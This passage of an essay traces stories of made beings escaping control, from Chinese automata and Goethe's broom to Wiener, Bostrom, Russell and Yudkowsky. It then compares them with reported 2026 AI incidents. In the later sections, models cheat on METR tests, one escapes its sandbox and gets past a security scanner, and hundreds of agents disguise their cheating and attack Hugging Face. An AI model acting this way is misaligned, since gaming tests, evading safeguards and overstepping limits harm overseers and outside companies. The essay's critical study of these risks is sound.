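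In a famous Chinese story, an automaton offends a king but harms no one. The story appears in Lie's *Liezi, Book 5* (1912), a translation of a Daoist text that tradition credits to a philosopher of the fifth century BC, though its present form probably dates from about eight hundred years later. A craftsman named Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that walks, sings in tune and dances. The king takes it for a man. Near the end of the show, it winks at his concubines and makes advances to them, and the king is about to have Yan Shi killed when the terrified craftsman pulls the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint.

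The king then experiments on the figure by removing its organs. Without the heart, the mouth can't make a sound; without the liver, the eyes can't see; without the kidneys, the legs can't walk. Delighted, he wonders aloud whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and takes the craftsman and the figure home.

The wink may be a small act of disobedience, or Yan Shi may have planned it, since the figure moved however he liked. The king blames the maker either way. But he calms down because he can open the figure and see what each part does, and the story ends with his admiration. The World of Chinese (2025) includes the story in a history of ancient Chinese robot fantasies.

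Other Chinese examples are mostly useful machines. Strange History's *Ancient Chinese Automata* (2014), a short blog list that treats most of its entries as fantasy, includes stone dogs that guard houses, wooden cats that catch mice, and a bird of bamboo and wood that stayed in the air for three days. In the one exception, a wooden carriage with wooden horses and a wooden driver ran away with its inventor's mother aboard.

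In a Buddhist legend that Adrienne Mayor retells in *Gods and Robots*, mechanical warriors guard the relics of the Buddha underground. They stay on guard long after the king who posted them has died, until the emperor Ashoka finds the chamber and overcomes them. Like Talos on Crete, they are dangerous only to intruders, and their fault, if they have one, is that they were never told when to stop.

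### What a catalogue of stories can prove

Folklorists have catalogued tales for more than a century, and their catalogues seem the obvious way to find out how common the pattern is. Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, from the 1930s, lists small elements of stories, such as a magic object or a forbidden act. Hans-Jörg Uther's 2004 catalogue sorts whole plots and gives each an ATU number, such as ATU 703 for the snow child. ATU stands for Aarne, Thompson and Uther, the catalogue's three successive compilers.

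*World mythology and folklore*, by Berezkin and Duvakin, maps motifs by region, so it is the most useful of the three catalogues for comparing cultures. Several of its entries are close to the pattern, but their definitions don't match it. "The objects' revolt" includes stones, trees and domestic animals as well as household goods, and they turn into wild beasts and monsters. A map of this motif would include stories with no made being in them. In another entry, a hero arrives in a country where objects attack people and turns the objects into the harmless things they are now, so people gain control rather than lose it.

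The entry for Prometheus is even less help for finding myths about technology. It requires only a strong man who confronts God and is chained for a very long time. The theft of fire has a separate entry. The best match, which resembles the story of the sorcerer's broom, is a magic mill whose owner orders it to grind salt but never orders it to stop. It sinks into the ocean and is still grinding, which is why the sea is salty.

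A complete map of these stories would not show how many times people invented them independently, because some were borrowed. Goethe took his story of the broom from Lucian, so it is not a separate invention. The story of Yan Shi's automaton may also be borrowed. The Chinese scholar Ji Xianlin argued that it came from an Indian Buddhist tale, translated into Chinese in AD 285, in which a mechanical man winks at a queen. If he was right, the Chinese and Indian stories count as one case.

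Stories can also spread when migrants bring them to a new home and pass them on to their descendants. In *Genes and Myths*, Korotayev, Berezkin and colleagues compared the distribution of motifs with that of genetic lineages inherited from the mother or the father, and found that the two correlate "rather tightly". Their results agree with genetic studies that trace the settlers of the Americas back to South Siberia, which suggests that the migrants brought many of their myths with them. The correlation doesn't reveal the history of any single myth, because it can hold across many motifs even if people invented some of them locally. Quilter, writing about the revolt of the objects, thinks that simple explanations by diffusion (the spread of a story from one people to another) no longer work. So the Maya and Moche may have invented their versions separately, inherited them from common ancestors,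 or done some of both.

The bigger problem is how people choose the examples. Suppose collectors had recorded a thousand tales about made beings, and the being escaped in fifty of them. A writer who searched for escapes could fill a book with those fifty, from every continent, and never mention the other 950. To find out whether made beings usually escape, someone would first have to collect all the tales about them, using a definition that says nothing about the ending, and then count the escapes. Even that count would probably be too high, because tellers prefer stories where something goes wrong to ones where a clay servant sweeps the floor every day without incident.

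### Does Japan tell friendlier robot stories?

The same problem affects comparisons of modern stories. *Imagining AI* (2023), an essay collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, starts from the complaint that Hollywood dominates how people picture AI, in the English-speaking world and beyond. The contributors describe how writers, film-makers and engineers elsewhere have imagined intelligent machines, and these visions vary greatly between religious, philosophical and literary traditions. This variety suggests that the killer robot is a favourite of one tradition rather than the natural way to imagine a thinking machine.

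Japan is the standard contrast. Its most famous robot is Astro Boy, who protects people in a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952, while Hollywood's is probably the Terminator. A common explanation is Shinto, in which spirits can live in objects as well as in living things, so Japanese audiences supposedly find it natural to treat a machine as a companion.

The medieval tools don't fit this explanation well, since they have spirits and still strangle people. Someone who believes that an object has a spirit may treat it kindly, but may also believe that it can bear a grudge.

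Astro Boy isn't simply cheerful either. A scientist builds him to replace his dead son, finds that he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. This resembles the first half of *Frankenstein*, but the abandoned creation becomes a hero. Other robots in the series do attack humans. Hollywood has also made plenty of lovable robots, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, so the usual comparison of Japan's kindest robot with America's deadliest exaggerates the difference between the two countries' stories.

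People's attitudes don't fit the stereotype well. In the 2000s, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about robots. The Japanese respondents were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. This is a good reason to doubt the simple contrast, but about half of the respondents came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They were hardly typical of their countries, so the survey can't reliably rank the countries by attitude.

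In *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White write about Japanese engineers who try to build robots with a "heart", and they treat the idea of cultural difference as partly political. A country that sells robots has an interest in being known as the place where people love them. Japan may still tell friendlier robot stories on average, but showing this would require comparing a fair sample of stories from each country, including forgotten ones.

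### How far "recurring" is justified

The pattern recurs in different cultures, but the evidence doesn't show that it is universal. Tools or made beings turn on people in Moche, medieval Japanese and European stories, though the Moche had no contact with Japan or Europe. Unless the idea is old enough for the first Americans to have brought it from Asia, people invented it at least twice. The examples that writers on AI usually cite include none from sub-Saharan Africa, Australia or the Pacific islands, perhaps because the pattern is missing there or because few of those writers have looked.

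Runaway is the most common form. It includes the servant of Chelm, the broom, the salt mill, the Clay Boy, Otesánek and the Chinese carriage, although several of these are European and may be related. Retaliation has fewer cases, but they are farther apart, in Peru, Guatemala, Japan and Shelley's Geneva, so it is more likely to have been invented independently. Disobedience is surprisingly rare outside Genesis. The Clay Boy, the mill and the carriage are not defying anyone when they fail to stop.

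## How did Norbert Wiener and his successors turn magic tales into arguments about machines?

Norbert Wiener noticed that magic in the old tales does exactly what people ask of it. Around 1960 he argued that machines able to learn would do the same, possibly too fast for anyone to stop them. He took his most memorable examples from the tales, but most of his reasoning came from cybernetics and a checkers-playing program. Later writers on AI kept the idea of a wish that goes wrong and gave their own reasons why it would.

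### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 Samuel Butler published a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. It is the best-known argument about machines before Wiener's, and it doesn't depend on a spell or a mistake. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that began with the lever and develops much faster than plants or animals. In his account, people act as natural selection does, because each kind of machine survives or dies out according to how useful they find it. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

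In the full text, which the blog Rough Type reprints, Butler expects machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. They will treat people kindly because they need them for food, repairs and help with reproduction. He then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The joke has a serious point, that people can have a working off switch but depend on the machines too much to use it. Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon*, where a country has destroyed its machines for fear of such servitude.

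Alan Turing borrowed Butler's conclusion in a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He imagines a machine that learns from a schoolmaster, who has one key for pleasure and another for pain. Turing expects that once machines can think, they will quickly overtake people, because they won't die and can sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that we should expect them to take control "at some stage", as in *Erewhon*. He doesn't explain how they would take control or why being cleverer would be enough, and citing the novel doesn't support his conclusion.

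### The program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thinks people dismissed Butler because they made the comfortable assumption that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it, so its maker can always step in and change what it does. Wiener's counterexample is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM.

No computer of the time could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Samuel's program instead scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The score combines several features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and each feature has a weight. If the weights were fixed, a trick that beat the program once would always beat it. But Samuel's program also goes over the games it has played and changes the weights to favour the kinds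 of position that turned up in games it won. In Wiener's example in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4.

After 10 to 20 hours of play, Arthur Samuel's checkers program could beat him. Wiener says such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

"Escape" seems too strong a word for what Samuel's program did. He wanted it to play well, so it was doing what he wanted when it beat him, and he could have turned it off at any time. He was also no expert, and Wiener reports in the later book that he started winning again after studying the game a little more. The case does show that a maker can start a learning process without foreseeing where it will lead. Wiener argues that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he could have beaten it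 easily. This doesn't quite follow, since a pocket calculator is better at sums than its designers, who understand every step it takes. The program's new weights are better evidence, because Samuel didn't choose them.

Wiener next claims that this kind of programming leaves the designer without a useful understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. He accepts that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is no use. This was a small worry for checkers, since Samuel could print out a short list of weights and read it. It is a much larger one for modern AI systems, whose behaviour nobody writes down.

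### Why a stop can come too late

Wiener argues that a machine can get away from people without being cleverer than they are, because they may react too slowly to stop it. A driver who sees a wall, for example, may hit it before they can brake. We control most things by feedback, which means acting, looking at the result and correcting it. An off switch is therefore not enough, because someone also has to know when to press it. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients fall over because they can't feel the position of their muscles, even though the muscles work.

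Wiener changes the story of Goethe's apprentice. In the poem, the sorcerer comes home and stops the broom. Wiener suggests that if the boy had needed to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. His other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner, who discovers that he should have stopped production six months earlier and now has a vast stock of bottles that nobody will buy. Although the factory is slower than a computer, the owner still loses his money because he learns of the problem too slowly.

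A small calculation, given here purely as an illustration, shows how speed and slow news work together. If harm builds up steadily, then

harm = rate × delay before a stop.

Suppose a broom pours 10 litres of water a minute, and 600 litres will ruin the house. The apprentice finds the stopping word after 40 minutes. By then one broom would have poured 400 litres, which the house can survive, but two would have poured 800 litres and ruined it, even though each follows the same order and he takes no longer to stop them.

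Now suppose he spends the first 30 of those minutes in another room and only the last 10 searching for the word. A switch on the wall would save him the 10 minutes of searching. With one broom, that would reduce the flood from 400 litres to 300. With two brooms, 600 litres would already be on the floor when he came in. The switch would still work, but the house would already be ruined, so someone watching the floor would have helped him more.

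The formula applies only to harm that accumulates. A machine that launches a nuclear missile does nearly all its damage with one decision, and stopping the machine afterward can't undo it. Wiener feared this kind of machine most.

### Literal-minded magic

Speed explains only why people might fail to stop a machine. To explain why they would want to stop it, Wiener turns to the tales, many of which he says assume that "the agencies of magic are literal-minded".

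Wiener's favourite tale is W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902). A soldier back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death, and the soldier, who was the second, won't describe his own experience with it. The husband wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the machinery has killed their son. The company admits no responsibility but offers the couple £200. They wish their son back, hear something knocking at the door in the dark, and use the third wish to send it away.

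Wiener wrote that magic of this kind follows the words of a request and ignores "what you should have asked for or what you intend". He thought that Russia and the United States might already be considering using learning machines to decide when to start a nuclear war. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to define winning. If that person forgot to include their own country's survival, the machine might win on points while destroying the country.

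The couple and the war planners both make the mistake of leaving out something too obvious to mention. But the paw does more than take the wish literally. A forgotten uncle could have left the couple £200, and that would have granted the wish just as literally. The paw grants it cruelly because the holy man who enchanted it meant people to suffer, to prove that it is foolish to defy fate. A machine has no such purpose, so Wiener needs another reason to expect the disastrous reading of an order rather than a harmless one. He has one for the war game, where a machine can gain points by sacrificing its own side, but he doesn't offer a general one.

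The tale of the fisherman and the jinni, from the *Arabian Nights*, fits Wiener's argument even less well. In 1960 he lists it among the stories of literal-minded magic, but nobody in his summary wishes for anything. King Solomon has shut the jinni in a jar. At first the jinni means to reward whoever frees him, but after ages of waiting he decides to kill that person instead. This is closest to retaliation, though the fisherman has done him no wrong. Unlike the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the jinni can be flattered, and the fisherman saves himself by flattering him into showing that he can fit back inside the jar.

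Wiener's general warning doesn't depend on either story. If we use a machine that we can't interrupt once it has started, he writes, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition matters as much as the warning, because a machine with the wrong purpose may be no more than a nuisance if people can interrupt it. Samuel, for example, could always have stopped a bad game of checkers.

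### Slaves, creatures and gadget worshippers

One way to avoid literal obedience is to have a servant intelligent enough to understand what its master means. Wiener thinks this creates another problem, which he illustrates with slavery. Slaveholders want a slave who is both clever enough to help them and completely obedient, but, he writes, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must have dominated their less intelligent masters.

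He names no such philosopher. An enslaved person also has wishes of his own from the start, while a machine might not. The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on a conflict of wishes. Even a devoted adviser will end up making the decisions if his master cannot judge the advice, so the master loses some control even though his servant has never disobeyed him.

In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener approaches the same relationship through religion. In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he says, the Devil plays a game against God for human souls. Jews and Christians traditionally hold that God made the Devil. The Devil would be a fool to play against an all-powerful God, and he is no fool. But if the contest is real, God could lose to something he made. Wiener asks whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature. He answers that one can,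 citing Samuel, who lost to a game-playing program he had written.

The program is therefore the evidence for this argument, while the scriptures only make the question sound important. They may not even raise it in the form Wiener wants. In Job, Satan acts with God's permission and must obey God's order to spare Job's life, which makes the contest look more like an experiment.

Wiener also argues against one of Butler's reassurances, that machines will always need people to reproduce. He describes a way for a machine to make a working copy of another whose insides nobody can see. Random electrical noise is fed into the hidden machine and a set of standard devices. The copying apparatus multiplies the hidden machine's output by the output of each device and averages the result over time. These averages show how much of each device the copy needs, and they can set the copy's dials without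 a person's help. The copy then responds as the original would, within the limits of the equipment. Small copying errors provide variation, so machines could in principle evolve. Wiener offers this as proof that such copying is possible, but he doesn't say who would supply the parts, and for the time being people would still have had to build the standard devices.

Much of the book is about people who want to give control away, whom Wiener calls "gadget worshipers". They admire machines for being quicker and more reliable than human subordinates, and for never talking back. He compares the servant they want to the Slave of the Lamp, who demands no days off, and to the workers in *R.U.R.* They also want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective. Shipwrecked sailors do something similar when they draw lots to decide whom to eat first, as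 do firing squads that load a few rifles with blanks. Wiener expects the official who starts the last atomic war to ease his conscience in a similar way.

He admits that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case. If he is right, though, none of the five forms of escape describes the danger, because the machine does nothing its owner objects to and the owner is relieved to be rid of the decision.

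Despite its title, the book mentions the golem in only two places. In the first, Wiener treats the Prague legend as history, saying that Rabbi Loew claimed to have brought a golem to life and persuaded the Emperor Rudolf that he could make gold. In the second, on the last page, he calls the machine "the modern counterpart" of Loew's golem. He never mentions the forgotten Sabbath or the rampage, so his golem is a symbol of anything people make that seems alive, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

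His remedy is to keep people involved while the machine works. He distrusts a purely "failsafe" design, which makes a device break down harmlessly. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding, but only because they already know that pumps explode. For machine translation, he suggests having an expert correct the machine as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil. He also proposes a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translates it back. If the result doesn't match the original, something has gone wrong, though a match would not prove that the Danish was good.

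The newsletter Pessimists Archive calls Wiener the original AI doomer. He did write that he feared the extermination of the human race, but in the same book he describes with obvious pleasure the artificial hands he and others were designing, which amputees would be able to move and even feel with.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who had lost to the program, was not worried by it. He answered Wiener in *Science* four months later, in an article titled as a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the central passage, which begins, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel says that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

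Wiener could have agreed with nearly all of Samuel's argument. His broom needs no will to flood the house, and the danger he describes comes from the subsidiary intentions. The owner of the bottle factory intends maximum productivity, and filling every warehouse with bottles follows from that by the rules he has approved. Samuel is right that the intention came from a person, but that person may not have foreseen what it would lead to, and may not like the result. The two men disagreed less about how machines work than about how often people will give them bad instructions and notice too late.

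Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was commenting on a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener expected computers to remain far simpler than the human brain and saw no dangers in them except "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel pointed out that computers had since improved far more than Wiener could have predicted.

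Wiener's explanation of the danger changed less than Samuel suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that computers might get the upper hand and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He had come to think machines were more capable, but his opinion of people was about the same. Samuel had a reasonable case in 1981, since computers had done a great deal of good and no learning machine had started a war. But Wiener's warning was about powerful machines that people could not interrupt. Few computers in 1981 were like that, so their good record is little evidence against it.

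Burck (1964) used the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate a fear, whereas Wiener had used the tale to explain how a particular accident could happen. *Will the computer outwit man?* opens with the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, which Burck presents as examples of a notion that has haunted people since the beginning of human history.

### From the monkey's paw to King Midas

The science writer Samuel Arbesman retells *The Monkey's Paw* to introduce the problem of misaligned AI, and credits Wiener with thinking carefully about it decades ago. Recent writers have mostly replaced Wiener's tales with their own, and some of their arguments depend on the tales more than others do.

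In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, told a wishing story in which whatever grants the wish has no malice. It is a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a stated condition comes true. A man uses it when his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't understand "save her", so he asks for her to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. He could add that she must be alive, but that condition, like each one after it, would still leave out most of what he wants for her. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

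Much of the argument is in the story itself. Readers can try to think of a better wish and look for the gap in it, and repeated failure is some evidence that people can't easily write down what they value. Unlike the holy man who made the paw, the Outcome Pump has no wish to hurt anyone. But readers can't conclude from the story that an AI system would behave like the Pump. Current chatbots often understand what people leave unsaid. In a note added years later, Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a machine could know what we value, and that the hard part is getting it to act on that knowledge.

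Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about sparrows. They decide an owl could help them build nests and guard against the cat, and most fly off to look for an owl's egg. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle thinks they should first learn to tame an owl. The few who stay behind to work on this find it very hard without an owl to practise on, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

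The fable illustrates his view that people should solve the problem of control before they build a superintelligence. It relies on readers knowing that owls prey on small birds, and gives no reason to think an AI system would be like an owl. But it is fairer to the other side than it first appears, because the sparrows' difficulty is real. Developers may need a fairly capable system to test a method of control.

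Later in the book Bostrom defines "perverse instantiation", in which a superintelligence meets the stated terms of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. Told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers rule that out and ask it to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their brains. These examples are very short wishing tales, and they show that a stated goal can have bad solutions. To argue that the system would choose one, Bostrom needs the further premise that it pursues the goal as written even when it understands that its programmers meant something else. Critics of the argument should challenge that premise rather than the examples.

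Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the same difficulty the King Midas problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Midas asks a god to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then can't eat. For Russell the myth is only an illustration, because he had already given a mathematical reason in a short comment for the website Edge in 2014. If a system chooses values for *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the rest to extremes, because it loses nothing by doing so. The objective of Wiener's factory, for example, includes the number of bottles but not money or storage space, so the factory uses up both for as long as that produces more bottles. Unlike *The Monkey's Paw*, Russell's argument explains the harm without relying on anybody's cruelty.

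In Ovid's version, Midas begs to be free of his gift, and the god lets him wash it off in a river. Russell wants machines to allow for second thoughts too, and proposes that they should be uncertain about what people want. In his example, a robot has a plan that its owner might value at anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. If the robot acts at once, the average result is +10, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits for her to decide, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves a plan worth +30 on average. Otherwise she switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative, so a robot that cares only about her wishes will let her decide. The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the owner judging the plan correctly and in time, so Wiener's problem of delay returns if the machine is fast enough.

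Russell's gorilla problem is closer to Butler than to Wiener. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Russell asks whether people could keep their power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. This comparison supports the argument better than Midas does, because it actually happened. But it is a single case, and the ancestors of gorillas neither designed humans nor chose what humans would want, while AI developers can at least try to do both with their systems.

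Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that trying would succeed with current methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a long story about an AI system called Sable, which escapes its developers' control and destroys humanity. They present it as one possible course of events, and say that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. The story helps readers picture a loss of control but doesn't show that one is likely.

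Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AI systems whose wants differ from their developers' aims in ways that are just as hard to foresee. Like the gorilla comparison, this one uses a real case, though developers can inspect and correct their systems during training in ways that evolution could not. The couple in *The Monkey's Paw* receive the £200 they wish for, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI system might not pursue its stated goal at all, so careful wording would not solve the problem.

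## Which parts of the stories match what AI systems do?

Of the patterns in the stories, literal obedience and disobedience are the most clearly documented in AI systems, and both often appear in the same episode. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked another company, in an incident with some features of a runaway. Displacement is still mostly a forecast, and there is very little evidence of retaliation. The stories also assume things that aren't true of AI, such as a single maker who brings a single servant to life.

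### Cheating on tests

The AI behaviour closest to literal obedience is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of a task without doing what the measure is meant to capture. In June 2026, it spoiled an attempt by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, to measure how long a task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could handle.

METR looks for a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, counted in the time a person would need for it, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, either by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model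 METR had tested with the same software. On one task, for instance, it got hold of hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

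METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The first is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried, and the last counts work the model never did. Leaving the runs out seems fairer, but then several of the longest tasks have no data, and the interval becomes too wide to be useful.

Wiener's literal-minded magic explains only part of this. A model that exploits a scoring bug is like Goethe's broom, because it delivers exactly what the score measures. But a model that uses a forbidden method to raise its score is disobeying its instructions. The broom had one order to follow, while a trained system is guided by both its instructions and whatever its training rewarded, and these can conflict.

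METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. METR's independence is open to question, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it reassuring that the model cheated and hid its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders can therefore conclude little from either good or bad behaviour on a test while they see only the behaviour. METR says that finding out whether a model behaves better or just hides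 its misbehaviour better would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### An instruction that the model broke

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best recent example of disobedience. The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods, and staff tried it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To reach GitHub, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a sealed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on this part.

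The model's two instructions conflicted, but that is a weak excuse for breaking one of them. The word "only" left little room for a public post, and a person who was honestly confused would probably have stopped and asked when they were blocked. A better excuse is that the model may have lost track of the rule. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made this model keep to its instructions for longer. Eve could repeat God's order when the serpent asked her about it, so a model that can no longer repeat its instructions hasn't disobeyed in the sense that she did, though it has still escaped its maker's will.

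Forgetting can't explain another incident in the same account. The model looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it found a way past the scanner. Unlike Adam and Eve, who hid among the trees after eating the fruit, the model said what it was doing as it went along, both in its comments to the user and in its own reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. When staff replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. A company has little reason to invent such failures,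 but it has reason to describe the repair as a success, and OpenAI gives no numbers to support that description.

OpenAI could stop its model, but it could not recall what the model had posted publicly. It closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The harm was trivial, and the contest arguably benefited.

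### The July attack on Hugging Face

The attack is the largest incident of its kind with a detailed outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI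 models and data.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got it, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks at any time by submitting the flags they already had.

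These agents disobeyed their instructions on a large scale, whereas a literal-minded servant would have handed in the flag. They had a good idea of what their examiners wanted and put great effort into faking it. Their instructions also made clear that they should use only the specified weakness. METR's evidence about what they believed and intended comes from their chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined it anyway because it would help the others.

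It could be called a runaway because of its speed. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Unlike the apprentice's broom, the agents did not multiply, since OpenAI had launched every one of them. Babel is a better comparison because their cooperation grew.

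OpenAI had already done something close to what God did at Babel, where he confused the builders' language and then scattered them. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the system that carried an earlier message board, which erased the board. Within two days of the restart, a new set of agents was communicating again. METR noticed that agents seemed to understand one another's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model or of similar ones. Unlike the builders, the agents still had a common language, so they only needed a new place to communicate.

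Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. On Apollo Research's scale this was probably a "bounded" loss of control, meaning severe but still possible to interrupt. But because the cause of the first stop is unknown, it doesn't show how to stop such agents again, just as an apprentice whose broom stopped for no known reason wouldn't know how to stop the next one.

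The investigation has serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the origin of the behaviour in training. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many too long for a person to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran roughly 5 per cent of the attackers. They did not catch these agents lying but say they might have missed it. The attackers' reasons are therefore less certain than how many attackers there were.

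The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents besides this attack across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. But a list of incidents, like a collection of tales about escaped servants, leaves out the cases in which nothing happened. Even in July, most of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents never used the message board, though perhaps only because they never came across it.

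### Displacement without a revolt

The main source on displacement is an argument about the future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) claim that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to take it from them.

They argue that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that the institutions need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour. Businesses therefore have to make what people want, and people can pay for it because businesses need their work.

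Suppose AI systems then become better and cheaper workers than people. Most income no longer goes to employees, so their wishes count for less in the market. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to do, which gives employers even less reason to hire them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

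In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

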